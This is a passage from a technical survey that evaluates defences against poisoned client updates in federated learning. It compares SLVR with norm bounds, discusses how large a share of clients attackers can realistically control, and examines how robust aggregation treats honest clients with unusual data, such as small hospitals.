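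The experiments compared SLVR with four other defenses. Two were norm bounds, which limit the length of an update. One based its limit on the median length of the clients' previous updates, and the other on the length of an update computed on 10,000 public images. The third defense, a norm ball, accepted updates within a certain distance of that public update. The fourth, a cosine check, compared each update's direction with that of the last change to the global model. SLVR had two versions, one that scores updates by accuracy and one that scores them by how confident the resulting model is in its predictions.

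In each cell of the table, the first number is the accuracy in percent under the most damaging of the three simple attacks, and the second is the accuracy under the adaptive attack.

| Check | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound from clients' lengths | 97.0 → 88.3 | 86.7 → 70.9 | 91.5 → 19.8 | 77.8 → 21.8 |
| Norm bound from public data | 97.6 → 45.4 | 86.3 → 58.3 | 91.9 → 18.9 | 78.4 → 12.2 |
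| Norm ball | 96.6 → 96.5 | 86.6 → 79.8 | 90.1 → 30.8 | 77.1 → 29.1 |
| Cosine check | 94.7 → 86.3 | 86.2 → 71.4 | 84.4 → 43.1 | 77.0 → 22.1 |
| SLVR, accuracy | 97.4 → 97.4 | 86.5 → 83.0 | 86.8 → 83.6 | 77.2 → 73.3 |
| SLVR, confidence | 97.3 → 97.0 | 86.4 → 83.2 | 87.4 → 85.5 | 77.2 → 73.5 |

On CIFAR-10, every check kept accuracy between 77% and 80% under all three simple attacks. Under the adaptive attack, both versions of SLVR kept accuracy above 73%, while the other four checks ended between 12% and 29% (guessing would give 10%). This difference would not have shown up with simple attacks alone, and on handwritten digits the norm ball did nearly as well as SLVR.

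SLVR did not do best in every test. When malicious clients added noise on SVHN, it reached about 87% accuracy, compared with about 92% for the two norm bounds.

Choi and colleagues also doubled the number of malicious clients to 20 and trained for 1,000 rounds. SLVR's accuracy under the adaptive attack was then 97% on MNIST, 87% on Fashion-MNIST, 83% on SVHN and 72% on CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST result is higher than the 83% reached after 500 rounds with only ten attackers, so part of the earlier loss was probably due to slower training rather than permanent damage.

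SLVR could plausibly do better. A norm bound accepts a short update in any direction, including the most harmful one, whereas SLVR accepts an update only if the model still performs about as well with it as with honest updates. It therefore checks for the same harm the attacker is trying to cause. But SLVR checks each update separately, and several accepted updates could do more harm together than any of them does alone. Its samples are also too small to detect a loss of a fraction of a point per round.

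### How strong the evidence for SLVR is

The low figures for the rival checks are more reliable than the 73% for SLVR, because one successful attack shows that a defence can fail. The 73% depends on how strong the attack was, and SLVR's designers also designed the attack.

The attack adapts a method that Minghong Fang and three co-authors published in 2020. The method replaces the attacker's real goal, a high loss at the end of training, with the simpler goal of pushing the model as far as possible in the wrong direction in each round. All malicious clients send the same update, and they estimate the direction of the honest updates from their own clean data. An attacker that planned over many rounds, or had its clients send different, coordinated updates, might do better.

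The version of the attack for SLVR was also more cautious than necessary. SLVR rejects only the lowest-scoring 10% of updates, but the attacker sent only updates that it expected to rank in the top half for accuracy, which excluded updates that would have done more harm and probably still passed. The published description doesn't mention the norm bound that SLVR applies alongside the accuracy test, so SLVR may have rejected some malicious updates that a better-prepared attacker would have scaled down to fit the bound.

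The attack used to test the confidence version was even less well matched to it. The only attack described searches for accurate models, but confidence scores ignore the labels, and a model can be confidently wrong. The 73.5% for this version is therefore weak evidence.

Choi and colleagues call their result an empirical lower bound on robustness because they let malicious committee members set their scores directly. This favors the attacker, but it has little effect in most rounds because SLVR's trimmed mean discards all the manipulated scores. The search for harmful updates was heuristic, so a stronger attack could reduce accuracy below the reported figure.

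The attackers also knew more about the rival checks, because the server announces their thresholds in every round, whereas SLVR keeps its norm limit and cut-off score inside the MPC. This secrecy is an advantage of SLVR's design, but it probably doesn't explain a gap of 44 to 61 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Attackers can estimate the median length of honest updates fairly well by training on their own ten clients' data. A fairer comparison would still include a norm bound with a hidden threshold.

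The tables also give only one result per check and don't show how it changes with the bound, although in the backdoor experiments the choice of bound could determine whether an attack succeeded. They include no results for training without attackers or for plain averaging, so a reader can't tell how much each check lowers accuracy when all clients are honest.

The accuracy experiments almost certainly ran without MPC. Choi and colleagues trained on a server with four graphics processors and measured MPC running times separately, with at most 20 clients. For ResNet-18 with 20 clients and a fast connection, the accuracy check alone took 429 seconds per round, or about 60 hours for 500 rounds. Running it with 100 clients, for ten repetitions and several attacks, would have taken far longer. Rounding under MPC is unlikely to reduce accuracy from 73% to 22%. The more serious gap is that SLVR's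 robustness figures come from 100 clients, while its running times were measured with no more than 20.

For these reasons, independent tests of SLVR would be especially valuable. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues cannot replace them, because none of the 17 defences it covers tests updates on clients' private data.

### How many clients an attacker can control

All of this assumes that a tenth of the clients are malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this share is unrealistic for large deployments and that simple defences are enough when the share is realistic. It estimates that an attacker could make at most 0.1% of clients train on bad data and at most 0.01% send crafted updates, which requires breaking into the devices. Earlier work on untargeted attacks typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious.

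Their argument is mainly about cost. In an app with a billion installations, 25% of clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent or build a network of infected ones, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep the software working as the training program changes. Anyone with such access could make money more directly, for instance through bank fraud. An insider who could control 10% or more of the clients would probably also control the server, and no check on clients' updates can fix that.

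At $25 per phone, 20% of a billion devices would cost $5 billion, while 0.01% would cost $2.5 million. For a system of this size, cost therefore rules out the shares of devices assumed in most attack papers, but a well-funded attacker could afford the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

They tested plain averaging at those shares with handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and shopping records. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

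| Task | No attack | Bad data from 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The figures for handwritten characters are uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere reports losses of about five points for bad data and two for crafted updates. The CIFAR-10 figure for crafted updates is also hard to interpret, since 0.01% of the 1,000 clients in that test is less than one client.

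With a norm bound, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Multi-Krum (which averages several selected updates) and the trimmed mean did no better at these shares. This matters for hidden updates because the norm bound is the only one of the three defences that a client can prove it complies with on its own. Some defences also reduced accuracy more than the attacks did. With no attack, basic Krum reached only 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for a norm bound.

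Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested the slow accumulation described above by training for 5,000 rounds while 0.1% of clients were malicious and sent crafted updates. Accuracy fell by less than 5% with the norm bound and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

Even a small loss of accuracy can be harmful. If a model could reach 85% accuracy but an attack holds it at 78–82%, the operator may never find out, because it has no benchmark for what the model should achieve. Lycklama and colleagues assumed that an operator would eventually notice an untargeted attack. An operator would notice a collapse to 20%, but probably not a loss of three points.

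### Best accuracy and final accuracy

The surprisingly good results for plain averaging depend on how Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy. They used the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, while Choi and colleagues used the accuracy after a fixed number of rounds. A model that reaches 80% in round 100 and falls to 20% by round 500 scores 80% on the first measure and 20% on the second, if the second is taken at round 500.

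With plain averaging, a single crafted update can destroy the model. In the test with handwritten characters, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, which is about three, at least one of them would be picked during about 90% of training runs. Most runs would therefore end with a useless model, and the reported accuracy would come from an earlier round. An operator could go back to that round if it had saved every model and had good test data to tell which one to keep.

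A norm bound removes this danger by keeping the effect of any single update small, and the 5,000-round test suggests that the bound also keeps working over time. The results differ from those in SLVR's tests mainly because the number of attackers is different.

| | SLVR's CIFAR-10 test | Large-population CIFAR-10 test |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100, all in every round | 1,000, with 25 in each round |
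| Malicious share | 10% | 1% |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy reported | After the last round | Highest in any round |
| Largest total shift with a fixed bound $B$ | $50B$ | $10B$ |
| Result with a norm bound | 12–22% accuracy | Less than one point lost |

The two tests used different bounds, so the totals are only a rough guide. But the results are compatible, and Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves found attacks that worked against norm bounding when 10% of clients were malicious. This supports the finding that norm bounds fail at that share, but doesn't confirm how far accuracy falls.

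### Small groups and later replies

The cost argument doesn't apply to small groups, where one compromised hospital among 20 is already 5% of the clients. For these groups, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that crafted updates are unlikely because the members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. They add that an attacker would have to control a member's systems for a long time, unlike in an ordinary data breach, where thieves copy information but leave the systems unchanged.

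No measurements support this judgement about organisations. Ransomware gangs take over hospital systems, and a dishonest member would not need to break in. Contracts let the other members expel or sue whoever cheated, but only if they can identify the culprit, which may be difficult when the updates are hidden.

The threat of bad data from a member's customers or patients is easier to test. With 50 organisations and a small share of malicious users, such data had no effect even under plain averaging. This held whether the malicious users were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few.

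The estimates for phones also rest on expert judgement, drawn from surveys and discussions with specialists. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs such systems. The estimates are therefore better informed than the 20% figure used in many attack papers, but the paper reports no counts of malicious clients in a real deployment and assumes that the operator can keep out fake clients.

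In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) dispute how hard it is for attackers to control a large share of clients. They accept that coordinating a huge network of infected phones is impractical, but argue that attackers do not need to coordinate. In their scenario, malware spreads through an app or a software update, and each infected phone poisons its own model updates without contacting the others. Two earlier proposals, MPAF and PoisonedFL, use fake clients instead, which Mouri and colleagues consider easier to detect.

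Their scenario makes an attack easier to run once the phones are infected. It does not show that malware could reach 20% of a large population, the share they cite as typically necessary. Newer papers keep reporting attacks that defeat published defences with less knowledge or coordination than before, but how many clients an attacker can control remains an open question.

### Stronger tests on updates the server can read

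Most recent work on evaluation concerns rules for updates the server can read. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, provide a software library that runs several attacks against each rule and reports the result for the most damaging one. If $\mathrm{acc}_a(t)$ is the accuracy in round $t$ under attack $a$, the library's score is

$$\min_a \; \max_{t \le T} \; \mathrm{acc}_a(t).$$

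A rule's score is its worst result across the attacks, so a rule that reaches 90% under one attack and 40% under another scores 40%. For each rule, the library also tunes the strength of two known attacks by searching for the setting that moves the rule's output farthest from the average of the honest updates.

An example with ten honest and two malicious clients shows why the minimum matters. A trimmed mean withstood one of the tuned attacks but did badly under two others, so testing only the first attack would have made the rule look robust. The score still has two of the weaknesses discussed above. It uses the best round instead of the last, and the tuning maximises the deviation in one round instead of the final loss.

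Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* that strengthening the median and the trimmed mean works better than inventing new rules. Their server finds the largest and smallest value of every parameter and selects the client update farthest from both extremes. It then adds copies of that update, which makes the set more uniform, before applying the median or trimmed mean. They report that in their own evaluation this outperformed existing defences on six datasets and against 12 attacks, including attacks by adversaries who know the rule and every client's update.

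These studies test aggregation rules on visible updates, not protocols that hide them. The tests often give attackers exact knowledge of the honest updates, which secure aggregation would conceal. Attackers can still learn the average direction of the honest updates, because the difference between two successive models reveals the previous round's aggregate. Secure aggregation therefore makes these attacks less precise but doesn't prevent them.

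In these tests, however, the server can inspect every update without the overhead of MPC. For 100 clients, finding the largest and smallest value of each parameter takes 148 comparisons per parameter, all of which would have to run under MPC before the parties began computing the median. A rule that works well on visible updates may therefore be unusable on hidden ones, or usable only in an approximate form that needs its own tests.

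### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation of a defence for hidden updates should include at least the following information so that operators can tell whether the result applies to their own systems.

- The attack should fit the exact defence, including every check it combines, and the report should say how the attackers chose their updates and how long they searched. Someone other than the designers should also attack the defence.
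- The report should list what the attackers know, separately for the rule, its thresholds, the honest updates and the honest data. Competing defences should face equally well-informed attackers, or the report should show how much a hidden threshold contributes.
- Results should cover several malicious shares, from about 0.01% for large populations to one or more full members for small groups, and state how many clients take part in each round. With a norm bound, the total possible shift over the whole run makes different experiments easier to compare.
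- Accuracy should appear for the last round as well as the best one, with the spread between repeated runs. If the operator is supposed to pick the best round, the report should say which data it would use.
- Training without attackers and plain averaging belong in the same table, since a defence that costs ten points when everyone is honest may be worse than the attack.
- Each defence needs results for several settings of its thresholds, chosen without looking at the test data.
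- The robustness and cost figures should come from the same model, number of clients and size of validation sample. If the accuracy runs replaced the cryptography with ordinary arithmetic, at least one smaller run should confirm that the real protocol accepts the same updates.

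## When honest clients' data differ or change

A defence against poisoned updates looks for updates that are too long, too far from the others or harmful to accuracy on other clients' data. An honest client with unusual data can send an update that is all three. Suppose most hospitals photograph moles with one kind of camera and a new hospital uses another. The model does badly on the new hospital's images, so training on them produces a long update in a different direction from the others. The numbers in that update may be indistinguishable from those in an attack.

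An operator who can read the updates might notice that the rejected ones all come from one hospital and examine them. When updates are hidden, the server usually learns only whether each client passed. SLVR, which tests updates on other clients' private data, hides that result too, so a client could fail in every round without anyone finding out. The model can still appear to work well in the server's own tests if the test data lack the unusual cases.

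Wrongly rejecting an honest client can also lead to further rejections. Honest updates get shorter as the model learns a client's data. If the server keeps rejecting a client, the model never learns that client's data, so the client's updates stay too long to be accepted.

Some differences between clients' data are lasting, as when one hospital treats mostly older patients. A distribution shift occurs when clients' data change over time or clients with different data join. An operator can account for lasting differences when choosing thresholds before training starts, but a shift can make those thresholds and any reference data out of date.

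### The error that no rule can avoid

Lasting differences limit the accuracy of every defence. Allouah and colleagues describe the differences by a number $G$. Let $H$ be the set of honest clients, $L_i$ the loss on client $i$'s data and $L_H$ the average of these losses over $H$. For every model $w$, $G$ must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2 .$$

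If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, the final model's loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible loss, in the worst case, by at least the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\, G^2 .$$

This is the last term of the lower bound discussed earlier, whose other terms concern privacy. It doubles if the share of malicious clients doubles, and quadruples if the distance between honest gradients doubles.

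The server doesn't know who is honest, so its answer has to work for every group of $n-f$ clients that could be the honest ones. Suppose ten clients each hold a number, up to two of them are malicious, and the server wants the average of the honest clients' numbers. Eight clients report 0 and two report 10. If the two that reported 10 are malicious, the right answer is 0. If they are honest and two of the others are malicious, the right answer is 20/8 = 2.5. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so its safest answer is 1.25, which is off by 1.25 in both cases. If the two unusual clients had reported 20, the unavoidable error would double to 2.5.

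Cryptography cannot remove this error. The malicious clients in the example follow the protocol and lie only about their data, so all their proofs are valid. Unlike the bound's privacy terms, this error term therefore also applies to secure aggregation and MPC. To do better, the server needs outside information, such as reliable knowledge that the two unusual clients are genuine.

The average loss also doesn't show which clients bear the error. If the two unusual clients are honest and the server returns 0, the other six honest clients get their own number, while the unusual two are off by 10.

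The bound describes a worst case in which clients differ along a single line. When they differ in many unrelated ways, the error can be much smaller. For bowl-shaped losses, the error of the algorithm by Allouah and colleagues depends only on how far honest clients' gradients spread in the direction where they vary most.

### Rejecting or shortening long updates

A norm bound can affect unusual clients more or less severely. Suppose that, of 100 honest clients, 80 send updates of length 1 and 20 have new data and send updates of length 3. The server sets the bound at 1.5 times the median length, as in RoFL's experiments. The median is 1, so the bound is 1.5 and all 20 longer updates exceed it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the 80 shorter updates all point in one direction and the 20 longer ones all point in another, at right angles to the first.

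| Treatment of long updates | Average step in the old clients' direction | Average step in the new clients' direction |
|---|---|---|
| No bound | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Shorten to 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reject | 1.0 | 0 |

Shortening the new clients' updates halves their influence, but the model still learns from them, and the updates will probably fit within the bound after a while. If the server rejects the updates instead, the model learns nothing from these clients' data.

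Rejecting updates that exceed the bound protects no better than shortening them against attackers who know the bound, because they can send updates of length 1.5 and pass. Rejection mainly hurts honest clients that do not shorten their own updates. In RoFL and ACORN, clients know the bound in advance, so honest ones can shorten their updates before proving that they are within it. SLVR keeps its bound secret, and its nodes reject updates that exceed it. The nodes could instead shorten these updates by multiplying every parameter by a hidden scaling factor. This would probably add little work, because they already multiply every parameter by a hidden 0 or 1.

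A looser bound helps attackers as much as new clients. If the bound were 3 times the median, the 20 new clients' updates would pass at full length, but every attacker could also send an update twice as long. The bound rises by itself only when more than half of the clients have new data. The median then rises to 3 and the bound to 4.5, which would let ten attackers among 100 clients move the average by 0.45 per round instead of 0.15.

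### SLVR's test with street numbers

Choi and colleagues tested how well SLVR and the four rival checks from the previous section handle a change in clients' data. They started with 100 clients that held handwritten digits from MNIST, then introduced house numbers from SVHN, converted to small grey images to match. Both datasets contain the digits 0 to 9, so a single model can learn both.

In one scenario, 20 randomly chosen clients switched to SVHN at each shift. In the other, 20 new clients with SVHN data joined the original 100. The shifts occurred every 100 or every 250 rounds. The rival checks used MNIST as their public data throughout.

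Both the norm ball and the norm bound based on public data rejected every update from SVHN clients, because those updates were far longer than the MNIST reference allowed. Choi and colleagues describe the same problem for the norm bound based on the clients' median length, but do not say how many new clients the cosine check rejected. Earlier methods either lost accuracy, by 30% in the paper's example, or stopped improving. SLVR kept gaining accuracy over the rounds and outperformed the other checks.

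Part of any drop in accuracy comes from a change in the test. After the first shift, Choi and colleagues measured accuracy on the MNIST and SVHN test images together. MNIST has 10,000 test images and SVHN has 26,032, so street numbers made up 72% of the combined test, although at first no more than a fifth of the clients had street-number data. A model that still classified 98% of the handwritten digits correctly but did no better than chance on the street numbers would score only about 34%.

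Choi and colleagues also switched off SLVR's own norm check for this experiment, to isolate the effect of testing on clients' data. That check uses the median length too, so it might well have rejected the SVHN clients. The version of SLVR that adapted to new data therefore lacked one of the full version's two checks.

The experiment apparently had no attackers either. In the paper's general set-up, 10% or 20% of clients are malicious, but the description of the shift experiment includes no attack. The results therefore do not show that SLVR can admit new clients while keeping out attackers. If every client was honest, plain averaging would also have accepted all the new clients, but Choi and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

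It's also unclear how much the fresh validation data helped. Suppose SLVR was set to expect ten malicious clients among 100, so that it drops the five highest and five lowest of each update's 21 scores. When 20 of the 100 clients hold images of street numbers, a random committee of 21 includes five or fewer of them in about 79% of draws. A new client's update should score best on those members' samples, so the nodes would drop its best scores. The update would then be judged on handwritten digits, where the old clients' updates probably do better.

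But with these settings, SLVR rejects only the ten lowest-ranked updates. It therefore accepts updates from at least ten of the 20 new clients in every round, however low they rank. This fixed quota may explain much of SLVR's success at adapting. It also means SLVR rejects ten honest updates per round when nobody attacks, probably from the clients with the most unusual data.

A more informative experiment would keep the norm check on, have 10 clients attack while 20 others change their data, and report accuracy separately for old and new data.

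### Averaging updates before filtering

Robust rules rely on honest updates being similar, so they can mistake unusual honest updates for outliers, as González and colleagues note. Their software library includes several methods that bring updates closer together before applying a robust rule.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, designed attacks that got past existing defences when clients' data differed, and proposed bucketing as a remedy. As in SHARE, clients are grouped at random, here into buckets of $s$ clients each, and the server applies a robust rule to the bucket averages. On average, the averaging within buckets reduces the variance of honest updates by roughly a factor of $s$. Karimireddy and colleagues report that bucketing made existing rules effective against challenging attacks, with negligible extra computation.

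How much bucketing helps depends on how the clients are randomly grouped. Suppose four honest clients hold 0, four hold 10, and the server pairs them at random. In 23% of draws, every pair contains one client of each kind, so all the averages are 5. In 9% of draws, every pair contains two clients of the same kind, so the averages are as far apart as the original values. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that bucketing therefore guarantees no improvement in the worst case, whatever the bucket size, and that attackers can do the most damage in rounds when the grouping leaves the averages far apart. As with SHARE's groups, each attacker may also spoil a different bucket.

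Malkani (2026) explains in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that small groups of hospitals can hardly use bucketing. Four hospitals form only two pairs, so one attacker spoils half the pairs. Six hospitals form three pairs, so most pairs stay clean if there is one attacker, but two attackers can spoil two of the three.

*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead. The server replaces each update $u_i$ by the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including $u_i$ itself:

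$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j \in N_i} u_j ,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. It then applies a robust rule to the mixed updates $y_i$.

Suppose four honest clients propose 4, 5, 6 and 30 for a parameter, an average of 11.25. The 30 comes from a client with unusual data. A fifth client is malicious.

| Malicious value | Median | Median after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 |

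When the attacker sends 90, the four nearest neighbours of every honest value are the four honest values, including itself. Their mixed values are all 11.25, and the unusual client keeps its full influence. When the attacker sends 3, it blends in with the ordinary clients, and the unusual client looks like the outlier. Mixing then does slightly worse than the plain median. The lower bound implies that no rule can be right in both situations without information about which clients are honest.

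In experiments in *Fixing by Mixing*, the server's estimate of the honest average was more accurate with mixing than with bucketing throughout training. But mixing does not make every aggregation rule safe. In the example by González and colleagues, where honest clients had very different data, a trimmed mean did badly under two attacks even though the server had already clipped and mixed the updates.

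### Mixing hidden updates

Bucketing works with ordinary secure aggregation, within the same limits on group size and repeated grouping as SHARE.

Mixing is harder because the server needs to know which updates are close to each other. It also must not see the mixed updates, since $n$ different averages of the same $n$ updates could let it work out the individual ones. To take a median after mixing, the parties would have to compare the hidden mixed updates under MPC for every parameter.

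Krum would be easier to combine with mixing. The difference between two mixed updates is a weighted sum $\sum_j c_j u_j$ in which the weights $c_j$ add up to zero, and its squared length follows from the distances between the original updates:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j c_j u_j \Big\rVert^2 = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\sum_{l} c_j c_l\, \lVert u_j - u_l\rVert^2 .$$

BREA and ByzSecAgg already reveal those distances to the server, so it could choose the neighbours, calculate the distances after mixing and run Krum in plaintext. The clients would then add up their shares of the $n-f$ chosen updates. This would output an average of many updates, whereas basic Krum outputs a single client's update. The combination is only a possibility and would need its own tests against adaptive attacks.

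### Correcting updates instead of rejecting them

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, turn deviating updates towards a reference. With an update $u$, a reference $r$ and the angle $\theta$ between them, the corrected update is

$$v = (1-\lambda)\,u + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}\,r, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

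where $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the correction. With $c = 0.5$, an update of length 3 at right angles to the reference becomes 1.5 in its own direction plus 1.5 in the reference's direction. An unusual client therefore still contributes something new.

In the basic method, the reference comes from past updates. In the attack-resistant version, the server computes it from a small, vetted dataset, much as FLTrust does. Xiao and colleagues report that this version coped better than FLTrust with very uneven data and large numbers of malicious clients. But if the vetted dataset contains only the old kind of data, the correction will pull new clients' updates towards the old direction in every round. The operator has to keep the dataset up to date, which is difficult when clients' data are private.

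### Which honest clients lose influence

Malkani tested whether robust rules discount the smallest clients, using three medical datasets with their natural divisions between hospitals or regions. The test comprised 54,214 training runs on updates that the server could read. Each hospital, and each pair of hospitals where the rule allowed it, took a turn as the attacker. The models were small, such as logistic regression, so the results may not carry over to large networks.

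The median, the trimmed mean and two similar rules gave the least influence to whichever hospital had the most unusual updates. For heart disease, this was the Swiss hospital, the smallest of the four, with 6% of the training data. For breast cancer and skin lesions, it tended to be the larger institutions, which had the most to contribute. In those two tasks, the correlation between an institution's size and its influence was between −0.35 and −0.77.

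Malkani also measured how much losing a hospital's honest data harms training, by comparing training under attack with training in which the attacking hospital was absent and everything else stayed the same. The table gives the loss in percentage points when the largest hospital attacked, for rules that ignore hospitals' sizes when filtering.

| Dataset | Largest hospital's share | Loss from missing honest data | Further loss from the attack |
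|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 41% | 15.0–19.1 | At most 2.6 |
| Skin lesions | 53% | 7.5–10.4 | 2.3–3.8 |

Most of the damage came from losing the hospital's data, not from its harmful updates. A defence that mistakenly excludes such a hospital would cause a similar loss without any attack.

Weighting hospitals by the size of their datasets avoids this but can let one of them control the result. In the skin-lesion data, one centre holds more than half of all training images, so a weighted median always equals that centre's update. When that centre attacked, the rules that depend on these weights lost 16.1 to 25.1 points from the attack itself. A weighted median is also a poor choice when updates must stay hidden, because its output would reveal the largest centre's update in full.

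Fair training methods can make honest clients even harder to tell from attackers, because some of these methods give more weight to clients that the model serves badly. In the method that *FUSE* (2026) studies, a client multiplies its update by $F^q$, where $F$ is its loss and $q$ controls how strongly the loss affects the update. If $q = 1$ and two clients start with updates of equal length, a client with three times the other's loss sends an update three times as long. *FUSE* concludes that length alone cannot distinguish such a client from an attacker that scales up its update. Its remedy again requires a small, trusted set of labelled data.

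Tests of a defence should therefore report how often it rejects honest clients. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) measures this as the false positive rate, the share of honest clients that a defence classifies as malicious. An average rate can still hide an unfair pattern. A rate of 5% could mean that each honest client is rejected in one round out of 20, or that the same five out of 100 are rejected in every round. The first case slows training slightly, while the second excludes those five clients' data completely.

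The paper also warns that permanently removing clients after detection could exclude honest ones. An honest client with an independent 1% chance of failing in each round would have an over 99% chance of failing at least once in 500 rounds. Removing clients after a single failure would therefore eventually exclude every hospital in a group that takes part in every round. Removing clients only after repeated failures would spare most ordinary clients, but not an honest one whose data are always unusual.
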